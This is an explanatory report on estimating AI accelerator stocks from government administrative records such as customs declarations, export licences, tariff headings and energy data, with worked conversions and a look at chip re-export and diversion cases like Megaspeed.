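# Using government administrative records to measure AI compute

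## What is being counted, and which government files bear on it

AI compute is the computing power available for building and running artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which few official statistics count directly. But governments hold many records on them. Customs officers take a declaration when chips cross a border, licensing offices decide who abroad may buy them, and planning offices approve the buildings that house them. These files are administrative records, which a government body holds because it taxes, licenses, regulates or buys something, rather than to measure it. Analysts can use them to estimate how many AI chips exist, where they are and how many more are coming, but only if they keep in mind what each file was for.

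### Chips, servers and data centres

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train AI models (produce them from data) and to run them afterwards. It mostly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, doing many of these operations at once, while the central processor in an ordinary computer handles all sorts of tasks. The most familiar accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

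Accelerators usually work in groups. NVIDIA lists its H100, a GPU that first shipped in 2022, in servers that hold four or eight. The Blackwell chips that followed go mostly into racks of 72, according to Epoch AI, a research group that makes estimates about AI hardware. A data centre is a building that houses these machines and supplies their power and cooling. The largest are called hyperscale, which by the industry's rule of thumb means at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 megawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The report also describes colocation, in which a landlord rents space to other firms. The company named on a building permit may therefore own none of the chips inside.

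### Why a government would want the number

Some rules cannot work without counting chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of advanced chips, stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions instead. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Enforcing this limit requires counting both the shipments to China and Macau and those to US customers.

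Officials also want to compare countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that was warning against chip sales to China, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that without exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the performance in its dataset at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Electricity use is another quantity of interest. US data centres of every kind used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI system of 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power.

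The main reason to use administrative records is that companies have to file them. A company that wants its goods to move cannot ignore a customs declaration or a licence application as it can a survey. When the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistical agency for energy, ran a pilot study of data centres' energy use, it approached 50 facilities and nine answered. Administrative records also already exist, and a false statement in them can bring a penalty.

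### Six stages at which a chip can enter a count

A chip can be counted when it is ordered, licensed for export, shipped, installed, powered or used. In the US, the order comes before the licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a purchase order with each export licence application for AI chips. The order may be conditional on approval, and the licence is generally limited to the quantity ordered.

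Suppose a cloud company abroad orders 10,000 H100s in eight-GPU servers. On 30 June the position might be this:

| Stage | Chips | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 10,000 | Buyer and seller have signed |
| Licensed | 8,000 | BIS has approved one site and is still reviewing the other |
| Shipped | 6,000 | 750 servers have left the exporting country |
| Installed | 4,000 | Technicians have fitted 500 servers; 250 are in transit or in a warehouse |
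| Powered | 3,200 | The substation can carry only 400 servers so far |
| Used | 2,400 | Customers' work occupies 300 servers; 100 stand idle |

Every figure is correct, and there are others. Trade statistics published that day might run only to the end of April, when 2,000 chips had left, and might list those chips as 250 servers.

The right figure depends on the purpose. Export control enforcers need to know how many chips were shipped, and grid planners need to know how many are drawing power. The usual question, how much compute a country has, is about the installed stock, meaning the accelerators in place at a given date. That stock is the total of past shipments minus the chips that are still in boxes, have worn out, or have been scrapped. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years.

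Export licensing records can give very different totals depending on whether one counts chips requested, approved or shipped. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that companies had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Reuters reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The tables, dated 11 May, label the approved entries "Approved, not shipped", which would put the count of shipped chips at zero (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

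"Used" is also ambiguous because the user and the owner are often different companies, so even a perfect register of owners would not show who can train a large model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, and that a large part of Google's chips is not available to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

### Units

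A chip count can refer to dies, the separate pieces of silicon, or to the packages that hold them. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI reads the figure as three million GPUs.

Chips also differ in computing power, and the mix changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs by its supplier Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power in those shipments doubled. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times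 as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's cumulative total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

US export files use a different unit, total processing performance or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

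TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each such step as two operations, so a datasheet's figure for operations per second already includes it. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and NVIDIA states in a footnote that the rate is half as high without it. The rule wants the rate without the shortcut:

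1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same TPP for both formats (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). A reader who misses the footnote and uses the sparse figure would get 31,664 instead. The same mistake would affect the H200, which has the same logic die as the H100. The January 2026 rule admits the H200 to case-by-case review because its TPP is below 21,000, but the sparse figure would make it appear to exceed that limit.

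Dividing TPP by 15,832 gives H100-equivalents for chips whose TPP is the same at every bit length, but not for some newer ones. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. Three times the operations at half the bit length gives 1.5 times the TPP, and the export rule uses the format with the highest TPP. The division would therefore overstate a B300 fleet by 50% relative to Epoch AI's 8-bit definition. The institute's range of 21 to 49 also results from the choice of format. Neither unit accounts for memory, which is the H200's main advantage over the H100 and matters a lot for running models.

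Electricity records use megawatts (millions of watts), which measure the rate of use at a given moment, and megawatt-hours, which measure the total used over time. In the U.S. Energy Information Administration's example, a 1-megawatt generator running at full capacity for an hour produces 1 megawatt-hour. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts, excluding the rest of the server and the cooling. Power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total electricity use to its computing equipment's use, accounts for the cooling. Over 30 days at full power, the 10,000 chips use 5,040 megawatt-hours. A bill for half that amount could come from 5,000 chips at full power or 10,000 at half power.

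### The records

Seven kinds of record recur in this work. The delays below are typical of the United States, and other countries differ.

| Record | Who holds it | Stage it covers | How soon it is available | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs declarations | Customs and statistical agencies | Shipped, if the goods cross a border | Monthly totals, usually within two months | Totals by product and country; single declarations rarely |
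| Export licences | BIS; licensing offices elsewhere | Ordered and licensed | Immediately to licensing officials | Seldom, beyond summaries |
| Energy statistics | EIA; energy agencies elsewhere | Powered | Two months to more than a year | Totals by sector or region; seldom single sites |
| Connection requests | Utilities and grid operators; regulators receive some in filings | Planned, often before any chip order | Often years before power flows | Partly; customers' names are often missing |
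| Site permits | Local planning offices and environmental regulators | Planned or under construction | Months or years before chips arrive | Mostly |
| Cloud customer files | Cloud providers; governments obtain parts of them | Used | When a rule or an order requires disclosure | No |
| Public contracts | Government purchasing offices | Ordered, sometimes delivered | Days to months after the award | Mostly, except secret work |

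Apart from occasional government contracts, no row covers the installed stage, which people ask about most often. Analysts have to estimate what is installed from shipments and power use. Cloud customer files are a borderline case because they are company records until a rule requires companies to give them to the government. The January 2026 rule partly does this by requiring applicants to list the chips' remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

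### Why data collected for one purpose misleads when used for another

A customs file can contain every declaration for a year and still give the wrong number of chips, because it was made for a purpose other than counting them. Adding another year of declarations will not fix this, whereas a survey of nine data centres would improve if it covered more of them.

Part of the trouble is that a file contains only what the law required people to report. An H100 that moves from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Ohio produces no export licence or customs declaration. Electricity records have the opposite problem, because they include computing unrelated to AI. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of data centres' energy use. The share has probably risen since, but a regional total for data centres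 still includes a lot of electricity used for email and video.

Definitions cause subtler errors. Customs services sort goods by HS code, the number under which a trader declares them, and these codes weren't designed with AI in mind. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that US imports under the code for GPUs were far smaller than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. They write that this is likely because GPUs cross the border inside servers or on graphics cards, which have their own codes. They also compared American and Taiwanese figures for July 2025. Both sides recorded roughly $13 billion of trade in three computer-hardware codes combined, but they divided it among the codes quite differently. This doesn't necessarily mean that either customs service was careless, since categories that work well enough for charging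 duty can be useless for counting chips.

People also file forms to get something, which can bias what they report. A developer unsure where it will find power has reason to request connections in several places, and an importer who pays duty by value has reason to declare a low value. The cap on sales to China creates a similar incentive, because the more units a seller reports having shipped to American customers, the more it may send to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check such statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. That makes the figure better than an unchecked one, but the seller still has a reason to overstate it.

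A rule change can alter the figures in government records even when nothing changes about the chips themselves. When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it expected 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they have a chance of approval. An increase in applications would therefore partly reflect the policy change, not just Chinese demand.

Out-of-date data is a bigger problem for measuring AI compute than in most fields. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, even an accurate figure for the same quarter a year ago would be only 40% of the current one.

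## Counting accelerators from customs statistics

Most accelerators in American data centres come from factories in Asia, so US customs has a record of their import. The record gives the dollar value and the number of machines, but almost never the number of accelerators, which an analyst has to work out.

### What a customs declaration contains

An importer, or a broker acting for it, files an entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The entry identifies the importer, the manufacturer and the country of origin. It has a line for each type of good, with a tariff code, a quantity and a declared value. The Census Bureau adds up these lines and publishes monthly totals by code and country. Individual declarations are secret by law, so outsiders can see the value of computers imported from Mexico in August but not who bought them.

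The bureau publishes the totals in two versions. General imports count goods when they arrive, while imports for consumption count them when they clear customs, which can be months later if the goods first sit in a bonded warehouse. Either version works for counting chips, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout.

The code on each line begins with six digits from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every trading country uses. Each pair of digits narrows the category. Chapter 84 covers machinery, 8471 covers computers and their units, and 8471.50 covers processing units, including most servers. Countries then add their own digits. The United States adds two for setting duties and two more for statistics.

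| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | An NVIDIA DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | An NVIDIA HGX baseboard, which carries several GPUs and the links between them |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | An NVIDIA GeForce RTX graphics card |
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | A server's central processor, before assembly |
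| 8542.31.0040 (US digits) | GPUs as separate chips | A packaged H100, before anyone mounts it on a board |

The first three examples come from de Soyres and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board. An H100 can cross the border under any of these codes, depending on how fully it has been assembled. A bare chip belongs in 8542.31. A chip on a card belongs in 8473.30, and Tom's Hardware's *Are gaming GPUs subject to new U.S. tariffs?* places H100 and B200 accelerators on the same US tariff line as graphics cards. A chip on a baseboard belongs in 8471.80, and one in a finished server belongs in 8471.50.

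The ten-digit US tariff code for GPUs covers only bare chips. Few GPUs enter the country that way, which is likely why de Soyres and colleagues found so few imports under the code. The copy of the tariff in HTSHub's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2025) does have separate lines for GPUs, central processors and signal processors. Companies report GPU exports by number as well as value, according to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*.

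*The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that servers made up about 72% of the value of US GPU imports in 2025, which gives an idea of how much the code misses. About 80% of US chip imports of all types arrive inside other goods. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the report with funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies and opposes tariffs on servers.

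### Why the Federal Reserve note adds three codes together

De Soyres and colleagues wanted a narrower measure of trade in AI hardware than the World Trade Organization's, which has roughly 100 product lines and includes raw silicon and chip-making machines. They left out laptops, which have their own code (8471.30), and also 8542.31, because it mixes AI chips with many others. They then added together the three remaining codes, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30.

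Adding up trade under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 resolves part of the disagreement between American and Taiwanese records for July 2025. The United States put most of the trade under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under 8471.80 and 8473.30 than under 8471.50. Estimating American server imports from Taiwan's exports under 8471.50 alone would give far too low a figure, but the three-code total would be about right. Gaps between two countries' records can also be a sign of diversion, but here the totals match and only the classification differs.

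Exporters' figures were still hard to reconcile with American ones in 2026. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* cites an estimate by the bank Banamex that Taiwan exported $72.2 billion of AI servers to the United States in the first half of the year. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) puts Mexico's server exports in the same months at $82.9 billion, and about 94% of Mexico's server exports go to the United States. Together, the two countries' exports to the United States come to roughly $150 billion. Yet *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States from all countries, so the categories evidently differ.

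World trade in AI-related goods, as the Federal Reserve economists define them, came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. Imports surged in the first quarter and then stayed roughly level through July. The goods' share of world merchandise trade rose from about 1% in 2018 to about 2% in 2025. Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States alone equaled about 14% of Taiwan's GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

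The note warns that its total may be too high, because the codes include ordinary computers, or too low, because some AI hardware travels under other codes. This uncertainty matters less for tracking the AI boom's effect on trade, which is the note's purpose, than for counting chips. A world total also counts an accelerator at every border it crosses, so one that goes from Taiwan to Mexico on a baseboard and on to Texas in a server adds to the $272 billion twice. Using one importing country and one code is safer for a chip count.

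### From dollars to chips

The Census Bureau publishes the number of units under each code, but a unit is a machine, which may hold no accelerators or dozens of them. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) reports from Census data that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. Through August 2026, the number was down a further 24% on a year earlier, and the average value had more than doubled. CCIA concludes that servers are getting more expensive, not more numerous. That may be true of machines, but the number of accelerators could still be rising. If an importer declares a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as one unit, that unit holds as many GPUs as nine of the older eight-GPU servers.

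So the estimate has to start from value:

accelerators = import value × AI servers' share of that value ÷ declared value per accelerator

The last term is the value of a server divided by the number of accelerators in it, so it includes a share of the value of the memory, central processors and casing.

This estimate assumes that US imports under 8471.50 were worth about $165 billion in 2025, which published figures roughly support. CSIS reports that Mexico exported $80 billion of servers that year and Taiwan $86 billion, a total of $166 billion before counting any other country. Opportimes (2026), citing the Commerce Department, gives $251.0 billion for US imports under all of heading 8471, which also includes laptops and other equipment, with $85.5 billion of that coming from Taiwan. CSIS's figure for Taiwanese servers is slightly larger than this figure for all Taiwanese computer equipment,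 so the two can't be using the same definition and data. It is worth getting the exact total from the Census Bureau's database before using the result for a decision, because a 10% error in the import value changes the estimated number of chips by 10%.

Suppose that AI servers account for 60% to 90% of the value, and that importers declare $35,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. The lowest and highest results are:

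$165 billion × 0.60 ÷ $50,000 = 1.98 million

$165 billion × 0.90 ÷ $35,000 = 4.24 million

| AI share of value | At $50,000 per accelerator | At $35,000 per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 million | 2.8 million |
| 90% | 3.0 million | 4.2 million |

The two assumptions contribute almost equally to the range. Going from the low to the high AI share multiplies the answer by 1.5, and going from the high to the low price multiplies it by 1.43.

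CCIA's figures for Mexico allow a rough check on the AI share. The check assumes that every machine in 2019 was an ordinary server, that ordinary servers cost the same in 2025, and that the average machine was worth 3.5 times as much in 2025. At most $1 of every $3.50 of imports in 2025 then paid for ordinary servers, so at least $2.50, or 71%, paid for AI servers. If ordinary servers had become 50% more expensive, the AI share would be at least 57%. Taiwan may ship a different mix, but the results for Mexico fit the assumed range and suggest that 60% is rather low.

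There is less evidence on the declared value per accelerator. CSIS estimates that chips of all kinds make up as much as 87% of a server's value in facilities built for AI. At that share, the assumed $35,000 to $50,000 per accelerator includes about $30,000 to $43,500 of chips, counting memory and a share of the central processors. Public customs data can't confirm the assumed value because published totals don't separate hardware models. CBP could check it using the invoices behind the customs entries, which describe the goods.

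Better price data would now narrow the range more than better data on the AI share. If the share were known to be between 70% and 80%, the range would still run from 2.3 million to 3.8 million, mostly because the price is uncertain.

### Errors in the conversion

The AI share is meant to remove ordinary servers from the count, but it works only for the customs code it was estimated for. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, counts $253 billion of "servers and GPU clusters" among US imports in 2025, close to the $251.0 billion Opportimes gives for all of heading 8471. Using the $253 billion figure in the formula with the same assumptions would raise the result by about half, to between 3.0 million and 6.5 million accelerators.

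*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) uses a broader definition, with a language model sorting ten-digit US codes by whether data centres need the products for their construction or operation. AI-related goods under this definition made up 23% of US imports in 2025. The figure is useful for studying the trade deficit, but a large part of it comes from goods that contain no accelerators. Sorting codes also can't distinguish between two servers that share a code, however good the language model is.

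**Assembly in Mexico.** Factories in Ciudad Juárez assemble AI servers from Asian parts and truck them to the United States. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026) puts Mexican inputs at 3% to 7% of the servers' value, so almost everything in a Mexican server has already appeared in some country's trade statistics. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that Mexico also bought $28.4 billion of finished servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, equal to about a third of Mexico's own server exports. An analyst who added Taiwan's exports to Mexico's could count most of that amount twice.

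Using only American imports avoids most of this double counting, but some parts enter the United States twice. According to México, ¿Cómo Vamos? (2026), Mexico receives about a third of US exports of AI-related goods. A baseboard might enter California under 8471.80, travel to Juárez and come back inside a server under 8471.50. Counting only imports under 8471.50 includes the baseboard once. To estimate the installed stock, the analyst also has to subtract servers that later leave the country.

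Importers who expect a tariff often front-load, bringing goods in early. De Soyres and colleagues think this partly explains the import surge in the first quarter of 2025. If companies moved $10 billion of server imports from April to March, then with a 75% AI share and $42,500 per accelerator, the first-quarter count would rise by about 176,000 chips and the second-quarter count would fall by the same amount. The annual total would not change. Quarterly figures therefore don't reliably show how fast companies are installing chips, and a surge in December can distort the annual figure too. Importers still had a reason to front-load in October 2026, when CCIA described government work on a tariff that could apply to data centre servers.

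**Assembly in the United States.** When a factory in Texas builds a server from imported baseboards, the server never appears under 8471.50, because its accelerators entered the country under 8471.80 or another code for components. If servers make up 72% of the value of GPU imports, as CSIS estimates, dividing by 0.72 roughly corrects for this and raises the range from 2.0–4.2 million to about 2.8–5.9 million. But some of the other 28% may be parts bound for Mexico that will return inside servers, so the correction can bring back the double counting that using a single code avoided. Customs files completely miss accelerators that are made, packaged and installed in the United States. The country has about 12% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, according to CSIS, and this gap in the data will probably grow as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expands in Arizona.

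**New generations of chips.** Suppose an old accelerator costs $40,000 in server form, and its successor costs $60,000 and does 2.5 times as much work. Imports worth $10 billion would then contain 250,000 old chips or about 167,000 new ones. If the imports were new chips, an analyst who used the old price would overstate the number of chips by 50%. If the analyst also used the old chip's performance, they would understate the computing power by 40%, because 167,000 new chips do the work of about 417,000 old ones.

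The 2026 figures are hard to use. If the $143.2 billion that Hsiao reports for the first half of the year falls under customs code 8471.50, the 2025 assumptions would imply 1.7 million to 3.7 million accelerators in six months. Some of the increase in value probably reflects higher machine prices. CSIS expects shortages, especially of memory chips, to push prices up, and more expensive memory raises a server's declared value without adding accelerators.

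### The January 2026 tariff

On 14 January 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% duty on a small group of AI chips, effective the next day. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains the text. The duty covers goods in 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, the same codes that the Federal Reserve economists chose. It applies only if the product is, or contains, a chip that falls inside one of two bands:

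- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The bands pick out very few products, as these approximate figures from manufacturers' specifications show:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a band? |
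|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

TPP alone could not distinguish the H200 from the H100. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the official fact sheet lists the H200 and the MI325X as the chips covered. These chips were chosen because of policy on China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of both chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The tariff looks like a way to collect that fee on chips that pass through the United States, since the named exemptions are for American uses and importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the chips.

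For an analyst, the useful part is the paperwork. The Federal Register annex created nine headings for goods in the three codes:

| Heading | What the importer declares | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | The chip is inside a band and no exemption applies | 25% |
| 9903.79.02 | The product is outside both bands | None |
| 9903.79.03 | The chip is inside a band and will go to a US data centre | None |
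| 9903.79.04 to 9903.79.09 | The chip is inside a band and is for repairs, research, a startup, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector | None |

Under CBP's *GUIDANCE*, companies filing under the tariff report the heading alongside the ordinary code and normally leave the goods' value on the ordinary code. A server with eight H200s for a large data centre would have both 9903.79.03 and 8471.50 on its entry line. Officials with access to the entries can add up the value and number of machines for each combination of codes, separating H200 and MI325X servers from everything else in the ordinary code. They can also use a much narrower range of prices in the conversion, because they know the servers contain one of two models.

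Outsiders can use duties to estimate how many imported accelerators were subject to the 25% tariff. The Census Bureau publishes calculated duties as well as import values, and the ordinary duty on these goods is zero. If a country's shipments under the three codes generated $50 million in duty and no other tariff applied, $200 million worth of goods were subject to the 25% rate. At $35,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, that would be 4,000 to 5,700 chips. Many of these could be on their way to China rather than to American data centres, so an estimate of the US stock should not automatically include them.

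An analyst can learn much less from the tariff about the main American buildout. Hsiao attributes the near-absence of duty on the $143.2 billion of imports to the data centre exemption, but the performance bands probably explain more of it, because Blackwell servers fall outside them and owe no duty wherever they go. Those servers enter under 9903.79.02, together with ordinary servers and most computer parts. Heading 9903.79.03, for US data centres, is also narrow, because the annex defines a US data centre as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Its total therefore includes only H200s and MI325Xs bound for very large sites.

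The split by use is less reliable than the split by chip. A startup doing research could reasonably choose either of two exemptions, and both remove the duty. Officials can check a chip's performance against a datasheet, but CBP's guidance doesn't specify a certificate to prove the intended use. The proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether to require one.

The headings may also change. The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report to the president by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips in US data centres, so that the president could decide whether to modify the tariff. Stan (2026) found in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the report was still unpublished in late August. CCIA wants the government to keep the exemption and drop the 100-megawatt threshold. That would make 9903.79.03 a more complete record of data centre imports,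 though it would still cover only chips inside the bands.

### Could new customs codes count accelerators?

The government can add codes quickly. CBP's *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2601 and 2602* shows that the agency created the nine tariff records on 15 January, the day after the proclamation. The government can also add a statistical code without a new tariff. Under section 484(f) of the Tariff Act, a committee of officials from CBP, the Census Bureau and the International Trade Commission can change the last two digits of US codes without affecting any duty. One regular round of these changes took effect on 1 February 2026.

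A new code would have to count GPUs that arrive inside other products, which the existing GPU code misses. The January tariff has a better test, because it covers an article that *contains* a qualifying chip. But its bands are too narrow for general statistics. A code for servers containing any chip above a minimum TPP would include Blackwell and later generations as well as the H200. Separate codes for several levels of TPP would also give some idea of computing power.

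Even that would leave the analyst dividing dollars by an assumed price. Requiring importers to report the number of accelerators in each machine, as a second quantity on the entry line, would be more useful. US tariff lines already require two quantities for some goods, such as a count and a weight. A company importing a 72-GPU rack knows how many GPUs it has bought, so the extra burden would be small. With that number and a performance level, the analyst could do the conversion without the AI share or the declared value per accelerator.

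Misreporting would still be a problem. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of language models that assign tariff codes, describes classification as a major bottleneck in trade, and finer codes give importers more chances to choose the wrong one. Importers would have little reason to lie about codes that carried no duty, but also little reason to take care. If the codes did carry a duty, as the January tariff does, mistakes would cost importers money, but they would also have a reason to lie to avoid the duty. In either case, CBP would need to compare a sample of entries with invoices and datasheets.

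New American codes also wouldn't change what Taiwan or Mexico records. The World Customs Organization revises the six digits that countries share only about every five years, and new chips come out more often than that. Until it adds a category for accelerators, or the main trading countries agree on matching national digits, an analyst could use the new American codes to count chips entering the United States fairly well but could not check the count against the exporters' records.

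The government would have to ask companies directly about chips that never cross a border. CSIS, for example, proposes that companies benefiting from a data centre exemption report each year where they source their chips and how much they invest in US manufacturing. If those reports also included the number of accelerators installed, they would cover domestically made chips, at least for companies that use the exemption.

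## Tracing chips that are re-exported or smuggled

An import record shows where a chip arrived, but the chip may later leave the country. Analysts counting chips in the United States can mostly correct for this by subtracting exports. The problem is bigger in Southeast Asia, where companies import many accelerators, some of which may have gone on to China.

### Re-export, billing and diversion

A re-export is lawful when a company brings goods into one country and sends them on to another with the required permissions. Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips. But since July 2025 it has required one to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance American chips, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). Malaysian officials can use those permits to work out how many chips to subtract from imports.

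*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering Singapore's market. Statistical offices generally exclude goods in simple transit from their trade figures, so Singapore's import totals may omit such servers.

A country's sales figures can also include chips that never go there. Nvidia reports revenue by where it bills the customer, and it attributed about 18% of its revenue for the year to January 2025 to Singapore. Physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1%, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

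Illegal diversion means sending a chip to a country or user without the required licence. Whether a shipment is illegal depends on whose law applies. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police are investigating possible false declarations about where servers were going. The servers may have left Malaysia even if the police never bring a case. By contrast, chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre still belong in Malaysia's total.

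### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror statistics are the exporting and the importing country's separate records of the same trade. Comparing them takes five steps:

1. Match the codes, combining several if necessary, as the Federal Reserve economists did for American and Taiwanese records.
2. Match the countries. Importers usually report where goods were made, while exporters report the last destination they know of.
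3. Adjust for timing. Goods that leave in late June may arrive in July.
4. Adjust for freight. Most importing countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports, and exporting countries usually don't. The main American import series also leaves these costs out.
5. Compare the totals and look for an explanation of the gap.

Suppose one country reports $1 billion of server exports to another between April and June, and the second reports $790 million of imports from the first.

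| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Reported exports | 1,000 |
| Left in late June, arrived in July | −90 |
| Left in late March, arrived in April | +50 |
| Freight and insurance, at 2% | +19 |
| Expected imports | 979 |
| Reported imports | 790 |
| Gap | 189 |
| In transit to a third country, according to port records | −130 |
| Unexplained | 59 |

If all of these were AI servers worth $40,000 per accelerator, the initial gap would represent about 4,700 chips and the unexplained part about 1,500. Even the 1,500 are only a reason to investigate, because many innocent things can cause a gap:

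- The exporter names a hub as the destination because it doesn't know where the goods will go next.
- The goods are in a free zone or bonded warehouse, which only one of the two countries counts.
- A trading company buys the servers and resells them at a higher price before they arrive, so the importer declares more than the exporter did.
- The two customs services use different codes or exchange rates.
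- One country withholds a figure because it would reveal a single company's business.
- Machines go back for repair, and one country records them as new trade.

The method also misses an important kind of diversion, in which a company honestly declares its servers on arrival in Malaysia and they later leave without a declaration. The exporter's figures and Malaysia's will still match. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese records may not help, since smuggled goods can be missing from both. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched shipment records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for perhaps 270 to 380 accelerators at $35,000 to $50,000 each. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the true total.

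To find chips that left without a declaration, an analyst has to subtract recorded exports and scrapped machines from a country's or company's imports, then compare the remainder with what is still there.

### The Megaspeed case

Bloomberg's reporters compared imports with the equipment on site for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Customs data from those two countries show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

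These records also provide some of the price evidence missing from American customs totals. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $33,800 per GPU across several models. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a batch of 17,544 GB300 chips from November 2025 at about $44,900 each. The $35,000 to $50,000 range used above for American imports therefore looks reasonable, if a little high for older models.

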